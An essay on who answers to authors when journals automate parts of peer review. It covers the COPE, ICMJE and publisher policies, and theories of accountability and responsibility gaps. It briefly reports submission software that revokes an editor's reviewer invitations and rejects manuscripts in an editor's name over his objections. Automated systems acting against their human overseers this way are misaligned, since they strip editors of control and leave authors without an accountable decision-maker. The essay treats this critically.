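# Accountability of journal editors when parts of peer review are automated and opaque

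## What editors owe authors, and which steps machines now perform

In peer review, researchers in the same field assess a manuscript before a journal publishes it, and an editor runs the process. In the early days, one editor in chief or a small board picked the manuscripts that would fill a limited number of pages. Journals brought in outside reviewers when science had grown too specialised for a handful of editors to judge, according to Horbach and Overgaard's *Changing peer review practices* (2025). *Acta Orthopaedica*, the surgical journal that published their article, did so only in 1971. Outside reviewers advise the editor, but Taylor & Francis' *An editor's guide to the peer review process* states that authority over the final decision "rests solely with journal editors or the journal's editorial board".

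The handling editor takes a manuscript through review and decides, or recommends, whether to publish it. At the large computer science conferences, which select papers in much the same way as journals, an area chair does this work. An editorial office handles correspondence and paperwork. The publisher owns or runs the journal and usually chooses its submission system, the software that transmits manuscripts, invitations, reviews and decisions. For a long time that software did little else. Horbach and Overgaard write that editors who once managed the whole process now share it with systems that handle initial checks and select reviewers. The decision letter still goes out in an editor's name, so an author with a complaint will address it to someone who may have done only part of the work.

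### One manuscript, from submission to appeal

Editorial office staff usually see a new manuscript before any editor does. They check, for instance, that the authors have supplied all the figures, a job that The Scholarly Kitchen's *Manuscript Submissions Are Up! That's Good, Right?* (2025) counts among the costs of every submission. Software can do much of this work by following rules that its developers wrote in advance. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers, reserves the word "automation" for this type of software. COPE's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Decision Making* (2021) gives the example of a system that holds a manuscript back when a particular file is missing. The same document defines artificial intelligence to include programs that learn patterns from data and then make predictions or recommendations that nobody programmed in advance.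 Its example is a system that processes a manuscript's text, searches a large database of researchers and lists suitable reviewers.

An editor can fully explain why a manuscript was delayed by saying "Your third figure is missing," but nobody can give an equally short and complete explanation of why a learned model ranked one immunologist above another.

The two technologies can also be combined. A program such as iThenticate measures how much of a manuscript's text overlaps with published work, and a journal could set its system to automatically reject every manuscript above a threshold. COPE describes that as a decision without human verification. The usual safeguard is a human in the loop, which can mean either that an editor must approve the machine's proposal before it takes effect, or that the proposal takes effect unless the editor notices in time and changes it.

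Integrity screening comes next. This is the search for plagiarism, doctored images, invented references and the products of paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated manuscripts. Editors and reviewers used to check for these by eye and did not always catch them. Frontiers, a Swiss open-access publisher, now uses its in-house software, AIRA, to run more than 40 quality checks on a manuscript in a few minutes. Frontiers states on its *Artificial intelligence* page that a human expert always makes the final decision, but that expert need not be the handling editor. The founders of the Alignment journal, a planned journal for research on making AI systems behave as intended, surveyed reviewing tools in 2026 and reported that AIRA's checks help filter out roughly 35% of submissions before they reach an editor. According to the same survey, Springer Nature ran a comparable tool on nearly half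 a million manuscripts in 2025. The trade news service Knowledgespeak reports that editors at Springer Nature look again at each flagged manuscript before anyone makes a decision.

Traditionally, the editor in chief then chose the handling editor, based on knowledge of the field and of who was busy. Journals on Springer Nature's system can still work this way. The publisher's guide *Assigning editors* also describes two automated methods, in which the software either divides manuscripts equally among the lead editors or matches the topics an author selects to those listed for each editor. Both methods are rule-based, so anyone who can see the settings could reconstruct why a manuscript went to a particular editor. By 2021, Frontiers had gone further, with its staff and chief editors using AIRA to identify suitable handling editors (Science Editor, 2021).

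The next step is the desk decision, in which the handling editor, or at some journals a colleague who makes the initial assessment, reads the manuscript and either sends it to outside reviewers or rejects it without their review (a desk rejection). At PLOS, a non-profit publisher, a different editor may take over after this point (*Publication process*), so the person who answers for the final decision may not be the one who sent the manuscript out for review.

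Vendors have concentrated on this step. In December 2025 the company Hum announced a "Fit Score" that rates every manuscript from 0 to 10 (ALPSP, *Alchemist Review Launches Journal Fit*, 2025). The score covers novelty, fit with the journal's scope, rigour and scientific significance. Silverchair, which owns the widely used submission system ScholarOne, advertises it as a way to make desk rejections in minutes. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, has published a design in which several AI agents assess a manuscript and stop early if it is clearly out of scope. The initial test covered 21 manuscripts, too few to establish an error rate. All of this is sales material, but it does show what is on offer. Unlike an alert about a missing file, a machine score for novelty stands in for a judgement that editors used to regard as their own.

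Once a manuscript passes initial screening, the handling editor finds reviewers. Editors used to write to people they knew or whose work the manuscript cited. Large publishers' tools now rank candidates by subject, workload, reviewing history and conflicts of interest. Machine learning conferences use OpenReview, which scores how closely each reviewer's publications match each paper and then computes an assignment within workload limits. When a tool only ranks candidates, the editor still sends the invitations, but some systems send them too. An editor at one Frontiers journal resigned in June 2026 after the software revoked invitations he had sent, according to his account in *Neuroscience journal editor resigns over automation concerns* (Singh Chawla, 2026).

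Reviewers increasingly use AI to help write their reports. More than half of the reviewers in a 2026 Silverchair survey said they used AI in their reviewing. Frontiers gives its reviewers a chat assistant that answers questions about the manuscript. The 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) gave each of 22,977 papers a review written by a language model alongside the human ones. The organisers labelled these reviews, which contained no scores or recommendations, as AI-written. Reviewers can also submit AI-written reviews under their own names without labelling them, and the editor then has to guess whether AI wrote them.

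The handling editor weighs the reviewers' reports and writes the decision letter. At this stage, AAAI gave its senior committee members an AI summary of the reviewers' discussion. Chakravorti, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 area chairs and programme chairs for *Beyond Detection*. One warned against colleagues using generative AI to draft meta-reviews, the texts in which an area chair draws the reviews together. Under Frontiers' *AIRA Review Guide* for handling editors, the editor remains responsible for decisions and correspondence, whatever the AI assistant contributed.

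An author who thinks a decision is wrong can appeal. Under Cambridge University Press' *Review process* for one of its journals, the author writes to the Editor, who reviews the appeal and makes the final decision. Software has made the least progress on appeals. In 2025, Allen-Zhu and Xu proposed that author and reviewer should each try to convince an AI arbitrator, reasoning that it is easier to judge an argument between two informed parties than to review a paper from scratch. They supported the idea with experiments on a real conference rejection, which is weak evidence for automating a journal's appeals.

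### Why journals automate

Journals automate because submissions are growing faster than people can handle them. *Is Growth Always Good News?* (Dahl, 2026) reports that ScholarOne journals received 33% more manuscripts in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, after growth of 17% the year before. Submissions to the smallest journals, which often rely on part-time editors and volunteers, grew by 81%. Reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). At the 2024 rate, an editor needs to send four or five invitations to secure one reviewer.

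Dahl runs ScholarOne, which sells tools for coping with the surge, but submissions have also risen elsewhere. Elsevier's parent company, RELX, reported in its *Half Year Results 2026* (2026) that Elsevier's submissions rose by over 20% in the first half of 2026. AAAI received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about double the previous year's number (Verma, 2026, *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*).

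Published output is growing far more slowly than submissions. Elsevier's rose by 7% in the same half-year. Much of the increase in submissions therefore ends in rejection, often at an early stage. Desk rejections on ScholarOne grew by 72% between 2022 and 2025, compared with 43% for all decisions. Authors whose papers are desk-rejected are the most likely to deal with a machine instead of a person.

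### What it means to answer to an author

Mark Bovens (2007), a scholar of public administration, complained in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* that "accountability", as used in European politics, can mean almost anything good about an institution. He defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning whoever receives the account. The actor must explain and justify his or her conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists that consequences be possible, even if none follow, because otherwise the actor is only volunteering information.

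Openness alone does not meet this definition of accountability. A publisher that lists its AI tools on a web page has disclosed information without justifying anything to anyone in particular. Consultation does not meet the definition either, because it happens before a decision, while an account is given afterwards.

In Bovens's terms, the handling editor is the actor and the author is the forum. The editor's obligation to explain the decision comes from the journal's policies and from professional custom, and Bovens accepts informal duties as well as formal ones. The editor meets this obligation if the decision letter gives reasons specific to the manuscript. The author can ask questions by replying or appealing, and can judge the answer inadequate.

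Editors' accountability to authors is weakest when it comes to consequences. An author cannot dismiss an editor or reverse a rejection. At the Cambridge journal, the Editor makes the final ruling on appeals, so an Editor who made the original decision would be judging his or her own conduct. Bovens's scheme allows for the author's lack of power, because the forum need not impose the consequences itself. Ombudsmen in many countries, for example, can only expose bad administration and leave it to a parliament to act. Similarly, a wronged author's complaint has consequences if the publisher takes it up, or if colleagues hear of it and think less of the journal.

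Editors also answer to publishers and readers. The publisher can ask about speed, fraud and cost, and it can replace an editor. COPE holds the publisher ultimately accountable for editorial decisions, whether a person or a program made them. Readers can ask why a flawed article got through. Neither group can substitute for the author, because they are concerned with different mistakes. Readers never see a good paper that the journal wrongly rejected, and the publisher may have no reason to look for it. Usually only the author has both the knowledge and the motive to raise that error, so correcting it depends heavily on whether the editor can explain the decision to the author.

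### Three reasons an editor may have no explanation

Suppose an editor rejects a manuscript partly because it scored 3 out of 10 for fit, and the author asks why. The editor can offer independent reasons, if there are any. Otherwise the editor has to explain the score, which may be impossible. A machine step is opaque here when the editor cannot find out why it produced its result. The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in algorithms. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) extends these from the models to the whole process around them.

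One source of opacity is secrecy, when a company or a state conceals how a system works. The obvious editorial example is integrity screening. The Alignment journal's founders found these systems to be the oldest and most widely deployed in publishing, and "usually closed source with scant public detail". Vendors have commercial reasons for secrecy, and publishers also have a more respectable one, since paper mills could use a published detection rule to learn what to avoid. Either way, an editor may see that the software has flagged an image without knowing what criteria it applied.

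Editors may also lack the technical skill to understand a tool. Some reviewer-matching methods are public. SPECTER2, for example, turns each paper into a long list of numbers so that papers on similar subjects get similar lists. An editor trained in surgery or medieval history could have the complete documentation and still be unable to say why a particular reviewer was suggested. A colleague with the right training could explain it, so the obstacle is whether such a colleague is available.

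Burrell's remaining source of opacity is the model's scale and mathematical character, which experts cannot follow either. ScholarOne's Editor AI Console, launched in July 2026, uses a large language model to summarise a manuscript's methods, ethics and readiness for publication. Editors can read and rewrite the prompts, the plain-language instructions that direct the model (Silverchair, 2026). This is a real improvement over a closed tool, but an editor who knows exactly what the model was asked still cannot trace why it described one study's methods as sound and another's as doubtful, because the answer comes from a vast number of learned numerical values that don't correspond to any human line of reasoning.

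A large volume of outputs can have a similar effect even when each one is intelligible. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends Burrell's idea to institutions and gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which has more than 1,250 devices to oversee. An editor with a few dozen new submissions could investigate any one of the warnings attached to them, but hardly all of them.

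Publishers can end secrecy by disclosing, and training or expert help can make up for missing skill. Opacity that comes from a model's scale is harder to fix, though the phrase "black box" overstates the difficulty. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that whoever selects the algorithm controls how opaque it is, that opaque models often perform only slightly better than explainable ones, and that useful disclosure is often feasible even for models nobody can fully explain. A screening tool could at least point to the passage or image that triggered its warning, so that an editor could check it. The paper also warns that a decision-maker may find opacity convenient because it makes accountability easier to avoid. At a journal, the publisher usually chooses the software, but the editor has to write to the author about the result.

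## How the rules make a person answer for the decision

No single body makes the rules for all journals. COPE publishes advice, groups of editors publish recommendations, and publishers write policies for their own editors. Nearly all of these texts make a human responsible when software helps handle a manuscript. They differ on who is responsible, for which steps, and how much that person must know about the software.

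COPE's 2021 discussion document on AI in decision making is the oldest of these documents. It came from a 2019 forum discussion, well before editorial offices used chatbots. COPE warns on the first page that discussion documents are not formal policy. An author can quote the recommendations to a journal, but a journal that does not follow them has not broken a COPE rule.

### The editor or the publisher

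When AI is used to make an editorial decision that determines an article's outcome, COPE recommends that an editor be directly involved, and it rules out leaving the decision to an AI tool alone. However, COPE holds the publisher accountable for the decision and, in a passage written for authors, the journal as well.

There is good reason to hold the publisher accountable, because it usually buys the software and can demand information from the vendor or switch a tool off. A part-time handling editor often can do neither. COPE is less helpful on what counts as an editor's direct part in a decision. An editor who reads the manuscript and overrules a machine's score clearly takes a direct part. An editor who clicks "reject" beside each title on a list of low-scoring manuscripts arguably does too.

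Kaebnick, Magnus and seven other editors of bioethics and humanities journals (2023) placed more emphasis on the editor's responsibility in *Editors’ statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies*, which they wrote within a year of ChatGPT's release. They argued that someone morally responsible for what the journal publishes should stand behind each decision.

Their argument that a chatbot cannot be an author draws on the same idea. They granted that a program might explain how it had produced an article, which is one part of being accountable, but argued that it would still lack moral responsibility, which only persons can have. COPE had taken a similar position in its February 2023 statement *Authorship and AI tools*, under which authors are fully responsible even for the parts of a manuscript that an AI tool produced. The argument also applies fairly easily to editors,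 since a language model can draft a rejection letter with specific reasons, but nobody can reprimand it or ask it to leave the editorial board.

That argument holds however good the models become, but others in the same texts weaken as models improve. COPE tied its recommendation to "this point in time in the development of AI", and Kaebnick and colleagues judged language models inadequate as reviewers "for the time being". Models have improved greatly since 2021 and 2023, so a journal that keeps a human in charge only because machines review badly has a weakening case. Kaebnick and colleagues also favored human reviewers because their journals exist partly to sustain a community of scholars in conversation with each other. They expected publishers to press for AI as a substitute for reviewers, and urged them to keep humans as the final arbiters.

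They also noted that their arrangement needs an editor in charge, while some newer publishing models have moved away from having an editor in chief. For those models, they mentioned that people had explored ethics audits, and also giving the publisher more responsibility in combination with an advisory board of scholars.

Medical journals have a more recent text. In January, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) announced that it had added a Section V on AI to its Recommendations, which many journals outside the committee follow (ICMJE, 2026). The section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, opens by making humans responsible for checking anything that AI helped to generate. It then addresses "editors/publishers" together, which leaves unclear which of them should act when a publisher has installed a tool and the editor sees only its output.

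A separate part of the section, ICMJE's *Editors’ Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*, is mostly about confidentiality. Editors should not upload manuscripts to AI systems that cannot guarantee it, unless the authors give explicit permission, and they should remind reviewers of the same. Editors should also ask authors about their use of AI and bear in mind that some will not admit to it. When a journal uses AI to produce podcasts, educational questions or patient summaries, ICMJE names only editors as responsible for their accuracy. It has no equivalent sentence about accepting or rejecting a manuscript, so responsibility for an AI-assisted rejection depends on the rest of the Recommendations and on the journal's own policy, which ICMJE requires every journal to have.

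Publishers' policies tend to assign responsibility to whoever uses the tool. Library Learning Space (2026) reported that Frontiers issued guidance in April 2026 for researchers, reviewers and editors, on the principle that "the human remains accountable". This makes sense for a chatbot that an editor chooses to use, but less so for AIRA, which checks a manuscript before the handling editor sees it.

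The *AI Policy* (2026) of John Benjamins, a publisher best known for linguistics, was last updated on 26 November. It requires editors who want to use an AI tool to discuss the tool with the publisher first and to remain responsible for human oversight. The publisher undertakes not to use AI-based tools to make decisions on publications. Discussing a tool beforehand is valuable because it involves the publisher before anything has gone wrong. But the discussion requirement gives editors no equivalent chance to object to a tool that the publisher wants.

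The signatories of the University Press Charter are publishers. Seven university presses, led by Cambridge and Bristol, launched it in November 2026. Lord (2026), in *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing*, gives the number of signatories as 108, from 26 countries. The host organisation's announcement, the Association of University Presses' *AUPresses Welcomes Announcement of University Press Charter* (2026), gives 138, from 31. The signatories' commitments include keeping "human judgment at the center of AI", in the launch release's wording, or at the centre of "their work", in the association's. The second version is broader, since it would also cover ordinary rule-based software. An author could not tell from either version whose judgement it will be, or at which step.

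The charter supports accountability mainly because of who has signed it, since publishers usually choose the software. The Association of University Presses adds that the founders invite signatories to demonstrate the steps they have taken, which is closer to giving an account than a promise is. More detail may follow, as Albanese (2026) reports in *Facing Uncertainty, University Press 'Charter' Calls for a Commitment to Scholarly Publishing* that several British presses are planning talks with funders, universities and policymakers.

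### Which steps count as a decision

COPE reserves for editors only those decisions that give an article a "final outcome", such as acceptance or rejection. For anything less final, it considers AI-powered automation acceptable, and "even expected in many cases", to speed up peer review, assess quality and move manuscripts along. COPE gives the example of a figure that shows a recognisable human face when the authors have supplied no consent form. Software that detects the face may alert the editor, who decides whether to reject the manuscript. The software may also automatically request the form from the authors, but it may not reject the manuscript.

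COPE addresses misconduct inquiries as well as acceptance and rejection. It says journals should not rely solely on AI in inquiries that lead to a retraction, an expression of concern (a published warning about an article) or contact with a researcher's institution. The screening that starts such an inquiry can still be automatic.

Elsewhere in the same document, COPE uses the word "decision" more loosely. When a system predicts which journal best suits a manuscript and assigns the manuscript there with no human in the loop, COPE calls this "an AI based decision". The recommendation about editors does not cover such a transfer, because it is hardly a final outcome. By COPE's usage, then, software may take some decisions alone.

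The recommendations differ on how much of the selection of reviewers an editor may leave to software. COPE's example of AI in peer review is a system that lists suitable reviewers and sends out the invitations, and COPE raised no objection to it. Kaebnick and colleagues wanted editors to keep final responsibility for selecting reviewers and to exercise "active oversight" of the task, with software as an aid. They thought replacing the editor here was unwarranted except in exceptional circumstances. As far as they knew, no earlier statement had insisted on this. A journal whose software invites reviewers unsupervised would therefore meet COPE's recommendation about editors but not theirs.

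Their wording on acceptance and rejection, that generative AI should not be the "sole basis" of an editorial decision, is weaker than it looks because almost any second basis would meet that test. An editor who skimmed the abstract for a minute and then adopted the AI's verdict would still comply. They gave a more useful example of acceptable use, in which an editor asks an AI tool whether an article's arguments have appeared in print before, and compared this with running a plagiarism check. The comparison is only partly right, because a plagiarism checker can display the matching passages side by side, while a judgement that two arguments are the same needs to be justified.

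ICMJE and Frontiers don't draw a line of this kind. ICMJE asks everyone to be transparent about AI use "at any stage of the editorial process", so the same duty covers a reviewer search and a rejection, but it only requires disclosure. Frontiers sorts uses by their impact. Before using AI at any key point, an editor should be able to answer yes to four checks on impact and oversight, policies and governance, permitted inputs, and verification. According to Library Learning Space, an editor who cannot should limit AI to low-impact tasks or not use it.

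Sorting by impact has an advantage over COPE's approach, since a badly chosen reviewer can harm a paper as much as a bad decision letter can. But it depends on the user's estimate of the impact. An editor in a hurry may well consider a summary of the reviewers' reports a minor convenience, even if it is all the editor reads before deciding.

John Benjamins's policy doesn't define "decisions on publications". If software scores a manuscript's originality and an editor then rejects it, the publisher could say that the tool only informed the decision. The policy bans reviewers from generating their reports with AI, partly on the grounds that the publisher, editor or author could obtain AI input themselves if they wanted it. So the publisher expects that editors might consult AI about a manuscript's merits, within the limits on confidentiality and oversight.

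### A ban that the 2021 document does not contain

In the preprint *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences*, Boos (2026) attributes a much stricter rule to COPE. According to Boos, COPE forbids reviewers and editors from using generative AI to produce review reports, editorial assessments or publication decisions, and allows supportive uses only if the journal discloses them.

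Under the 2021 recommendation, an editor may reject a manuscript after reading a language model's appraisal and agreeing with it, because the editor has taken a direct part in the decision. Under the rule that Boos describes, the appraisal would be a breach if it counted as an editorial assessment. Using several products that vendors now sell to editors, such as novelty scores and summaries of a study's methods, might also breach that rule.

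Boos cites the 2021 discussion document and the COPE web page "COPE Focus on Artificial Intelligence" as sources for the rule. The discussion document does not support it. It never mentions generative AI, has no rules on reviewers' use of AI, and expressly states that AI systems should "provide support" for people making informed choices. Any ban would have to come from a later version, but the document's web page, which COPE first published in April 2023, lists only the original version of September 2021. What editors may do was also still an open question in August 2025. The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025) sorted the questions from a COPE forum into four themes, and the first was what responsible use of AI means for authors, reviewers, editors, institutions and publishers.

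For an editor who wants to refuse a publisher's tool on COPE's authority, the 2021 document has only the narrower passage about final outcomes to quote. COPE may have adopted stricter wording since then.

### Whether the editor must understand the tool

An editor can take part in a decision without knowing how the software produced its output. COPE gives most of the work of addressing this to publishers, who should supply editors with guidelines, technical support and details of how the AI computes its recommendations. Publishers should also make sure that vendors are open about how they built and trained a tool, and should report any known biases. COPE gives the example of a tool that reports an author's citation count. Authors can inflate that number by citing themselves, so the publisher or vendor should either warn users or show self-citations separately.

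This is sensible, and the self-citation example shows that a useful explanation can be short. COPE's stated aim is for publishers to ensure that the people using a tool "have trust in the results", typically through a testing phase. COPE does not require editors to learn anything themselves. This aim is odder, because an editor can trust a tool without understanding it and would do better to distrust a poor one.

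In its policy, John Benjamins asks every user of an AI tool to understand the tool's properties, limitations and fitness for the purpose, and to check the output thoroughly. It holds editors to a higher standard, requiring them to understand these things "fully".

Taken literally, the standard rules out large language models, since not even their developers can trace how a model reaches a particular verdict. The wording supports a milder reading, because it concerns what the tool is like and what it is good for. An editor of a linguistics journal could find out that a screening model had seen little writing on sign languages during training, and could then disregard its assessment of a manuscript on that subject. This knowledge comes from testing and from candid vendors. A single editor would struggle to get it alone, so COPE's demands on publishers look like a precondition for John Benjamins'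 demand on editors.

Frontiers comes somewhere between the two. "Inform yourself" is one of the six principles in its guidance, and Research Information's *Frontiers issues AI guidance spanning full publishing lifecycle* mentions that the publisher also supplies prompts, templates, audit logs and worked examples. These help editors use a tool carefully and show afterwards what they did with it, but are less likely to help them explain a result.

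| Text | Who answers, the editor or the publisher? | Which steps count as a decision? | Must the editor understand the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPE, 2021 | The publisher, along with the journal; an editor must take part | Final outcomes such as acceptance and rejection | No; the publisher should supply explanations and support |
| Kaebnick and colleagues, 2023 | The editor | Acceptance, rejection and the choice of reviewers | Not required |
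| ICMJE, Section V, January 2026 | "Editors/publishers" together; editors for podcasts and similar extras | Undefined; disclosure applies at every stage | Not required; editors must know the journal's AI policy |
| Frontiers' guidance, April 2026, as reported by Library Learning Space | The person who uses the AI | No fixed line; checks at every key point | In part; users should inform themselves and verify |
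| University Press Charter, November 2026, as reported by Lord | The signatory presses make the commitment; no role named | Unspecified | Unspecified |
| John Benjamins, November 2026 | The editor, for oversight of tools he or she uses | "Decisions on publications", undefined | Yes, "fully" |

### What a rule about the final decision leaves out

Suppose an author submits a manuscript to a publisher with many journals. Software matches it to a less prestigious journal and transfers it there. At the new journal, a program ranks possible reviewers and invites the top three, two of whom happen to reject the author's whole method. A language model condenses their hostile reports into a paragraph. The handling editor reads the paragraph, thinks about it and signs a rejection.

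COPE reserves only one step for an editor, and an editor took a direct part in it. But the transfer and the invitations probably affected the result more, and nobody had to approve either. COPE would have the publisher disclose that these steps were automated, which helps an author who knows to ask. It is less clear whether the publisher is also accountable for them, because COPE makes it accountable for "editorial decisions" but doesn't say whether a transfer is one. The 2023 editors' statement would at least have required someone to oversee the invitations.

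Manuscripts can also fail without anyone rejecting them. In COPE's example of the missing consent form, software may write to the authors without involving the editor. If the person in the photograph has died, or the authors misunderstand the request, the manuscript could sit in the system for months. Because no editor has made a decision, there may be no decision letter to appeal against.

Boos has designed a system that deliberately tests this boundary. Three language models, running on the journal's own computers, score each manuscript from 1 to 5 on methodological rigour, statistical coherence, clarity and citations. Manuscripts that pass go to three human reviewers, who do not see the scores, and then to an editor, who sees everything and decides. At submission, authors may opt in to "AI-authorized rejection", which lets the models reject a manuscript whenever two of the three score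 it below 3.5 on the same criterion. The author receives the low scores and the models' reasons, but no reviewer or editor sees the manuscript. Boos hypothesizes that a private rejection will hurt less, but nobody has yet tried the system on real manuscripts.

A manuscript can be rejected for a fairly minor weakness, even if its average score is high. If two models give it 3 for clarity, which the scoring guide describes as "understandable with effort", and every other score is a 5, its average is about 4.7. The system would still reject it, because it checks for rejection before it checks for a pass.

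Boos argues that such a rejection may not be an "editorial decision" in COPE's sense, because no human adopts the machine's judgement. On this reading, the manuscript never enters the editorial process, as if the author had privately decided not to submit yet. Boos admits that this reading is risky and advises any journal that relies on it to say so in its public AI policy.

Boos's argument is hard to accept as a reading of the 2021 document. COPE refers there to editorial decisions "made by AI", so a decision can be editorial even if no editor made it. The argument would also let a journal avoid COPE's recommendation by removing the editor, because the recommendation would apply to a rejection by software that an editor perfunctorily approved but not to one by software alone. Boos has better grounds in pointing out that the author consents in advance and can revise the manuscript and try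 again, so the outcome is not entirely final.

The default setting, for authors who do not opt in, is harder to fault under COPE's wording and may affect more people. Under this setting, the models cannot reject a manuscript. They can only pass it on or return it for revision. Boos expects every manuscript to reach a human eventually unless its author withdraws it, but one that keeps scoring below the threshold keeps going back to its author. If the author gives up after the third return, the manuscript has not been rejected, so it is doubtful that COPE would require an editor to look at it or the publisher to answer for what happened to it.

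## When an editor can fairly be held responsible for a machine step

How fair it is to hold an editor responsible for a step done by software depends on what she could have known about the software and what she could have done about it. A journal's policy can make anyone responsible for its decisions, so being named in the policy is not enough to make the responsibility fair.

In an invented case, Ruth, a hydrologist, works part-time as a handling editor for a journal whose publisher has installed a screening tool. Daniel submits a study of groundwater that relies on six wells. The tool gives his methods 2 out of 10 and puts the manuscript on a list headed "likely reject". Ruth has 40 manuscripts to handle that week. She reads Daniel's abstract, sees nothing that contradicts the score and rejects the manuscript for weak methods. When Daniel asks what was weak about them, Ruth reads the whole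 manuscript for the first time and can't find anything wrong. Months later, the vendor discovers that its tool marks down almost any study with few sampling sites, including those like Daniel's, for which six wells are plenty.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for praising or blaming someone for an action, according to *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under the control condition, the person must have had enough control over what she did. Another entry, *Moral Responsibility*, says that on one standard reading this means she could have done something else. Under the knowledge condition, she must have known what she was doing and why, or have been able to find out. Philosophers usually consider each condition necessary and the two together sufficient.

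Ruth, the editor, had control because she could have sent Daniel's manuscript to reviewers whatever its score. But she did not know that the tool gave lower scores to manuscripts with small samples, and the list included no reasons for the scores.

In a second version of the story, Ruth has noticed the problem with small samples and complained to the publisher about it twice, but the submission system still automatically rejects, in her name, every manuscript that scores below 3. She knows about the problem but cannot stop the rejections, much like the position described by the Frontiers editor who resigned after software revoked his invitations. Either condition can therefore fail while the other holds. The remedies also differ, because a publisher can restore control by changing an editor's permissions, but knowledge requires testing and documentation.

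Ignorance is the less reliable excuse, because people can be at fault for being ignorant. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy discusses a popular way of deciding when they are, by tracing the ignorance to an earlier choice. On that approach, if Ruth skipped a training session on the tool's known faults, she would be to blame for what she failed to learn there. Rudy objects that this relies on too narrow an idea of control, and proposes one based on a person's capacities. On such a view, Ruth might be at fault because she was capable of reading the methods section and seeing that six wells were enough, even if she never decided to skip it. This seems closer to how editors come to rely on software, since few of them decide to stop checking.

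The plainest charge against Ruth barely involves the tool. She told Daniel that his methods were weak when she had not read them.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) argues that a person overseeing a high-risk AI system needs causal power over the system, access to the relevant facts, self-control and intentions that suit the role. The first two correspond roughly to the control and knowledge conditions. Self-control matters because an editor with an override button and a full manual may still be too exhausted to use either. The paper concludes that people oversee a system effectively if, and only if, they are morally responsible and have fitting intentions. If that is right, an editor who lacks the power or knowledge to be responsible also can't catch the tool's mistakes, so finding an editor willing to take the blame would not protect authors from them.

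### Four places where responsibility gets lost

In a 1996 essay, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that as societies came to depend on computers, people would suffer more harms for which nobody was held accountable. She started from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account of blame, under which someone is to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting faultily. She then identified four barriers to accountability, which make it hard to see who caused a harm or whether anyone was at fault, or let the software's owner avoid the consequences. She and her colleagues updated these barriers for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022).

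Nissenbaum called one of them the problem of many hands. Ruth's list depended on the vendor that built the tool, the company whose language model the vendor adapted, the manager who bought the tool and whoever decided that a score of 2 meant "likely reject". Ruth's click is the most visible cause of the rejection, but earlier decisions made it likely. Cooper and colleagues point out that companies often build models for general use and leave others to apply them to particular tasks. If nobody said what the model was unsuitable for, its maker may share the blame with the people who adapted it. In Daniel's case, quite possibly nobody in the chain asked whether the model could judge hydrology.

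Another barrier to accountability is the habit of treating bugs as unavoidable. The vendor can truthfully say that every tool makes some mistakes, and machine learning has made this excuse more plausible because statistical models do have error rates. But as testing improves, fewer errors count as unavoidable. If a trial on a few dozen well-regarded studies with small samples would have exposed the fault, the vendor can hardly call it bad luck.

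People also use the computer as a scapegoat. Ruth could truthfully tell Daniel that "the system" had given his methods a low score. Nissenbaum likened blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays a causal part but intends nothing. She also observed that once people have found one explanation for an error, they tend to underestimate other people's part in it. If Daniel accepts this explanation, he may not ask who set the threshold.

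The remaining barrier is ownership without liability, in which software companies claim strong property rights over their products while disclaiming responsibility for the results in their licences. Cooper and colleagues add that some companies refuse independent audits on the grounds of trade secrecy. They favour strict liability for some harms, under which whoever is best placed to prevent the harm must compensate the victim even if nobody proves fault. A court seems unlikely to award Daniel damages for a rejection, but the reasoning still applies to his publisher, which can insist on tests before it signs a contract.

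Someone may still be responsible for what happened to Daniel. Cooper and colleagues consider tracing harms through a chain of pre-trained models a solvable technical challenge. With access to the records, an investigator could probably find out who adapted the model, who tested it and who chose the threshold.

### Whether there is anyone to find

Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can be held responsible for what a machine does. He began with ordinary machines. The manufacturer passes control of a machine to the user by providing an operating manual that explains what it will do. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

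Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap. Their behaviour depends on what they have learned from data or their surroundings, so their makers can't fully predict it. He imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and nobody operating the lift told it to do so. Since it is unjust to blame people for what they could not control, Matthias concluded that nobody is responsible.

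Having an expert check every result is an obvious solution, but it can defeat the purpose of using a machine. Matthias considered this solution for a program that diagnoses lung cancer and called it "trivial". The program was meant for places that had no senior pathologist, and nobody would need it where an expert could check every result. Journals face a milder form of this problem, since Ruth can check some of the scores. If she reads all 40 manuscripts closely, however, the tool saves her no time. It might still be useful as a second opinion, but publishers mostly buy these tools to save time.

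Even so, the argument fits Daniel's case less well than it fits the lift. Matthias worried most about machines that keep learning while in use, whereas a publisher can usually insist on a fixed version of a screening tool and test it before using it on submissions. Although nobody could have predicted that Daniel's manuscript would score 2, it was foreseeable that some sound manuscripts would get low scores, and someone had to decide what would happen to them. Matthias allowed that the lift's manufacturer might be to blame for failing to advertise the dangers properly, but set this aside as "a different point". At a journal, responsibility depends mostly on whether people disclosed and planned for such dangers.

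Matthias also assumed that society can't do without learning machines, and gave planetary exploration and traffic control as examples. Journals managed without methods scores until very recently. A publisher may have good reasons to adopt them when submissions are rising, but it is choosing to take the risk. Matthias later put more emphasis on the people with power over the technology, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

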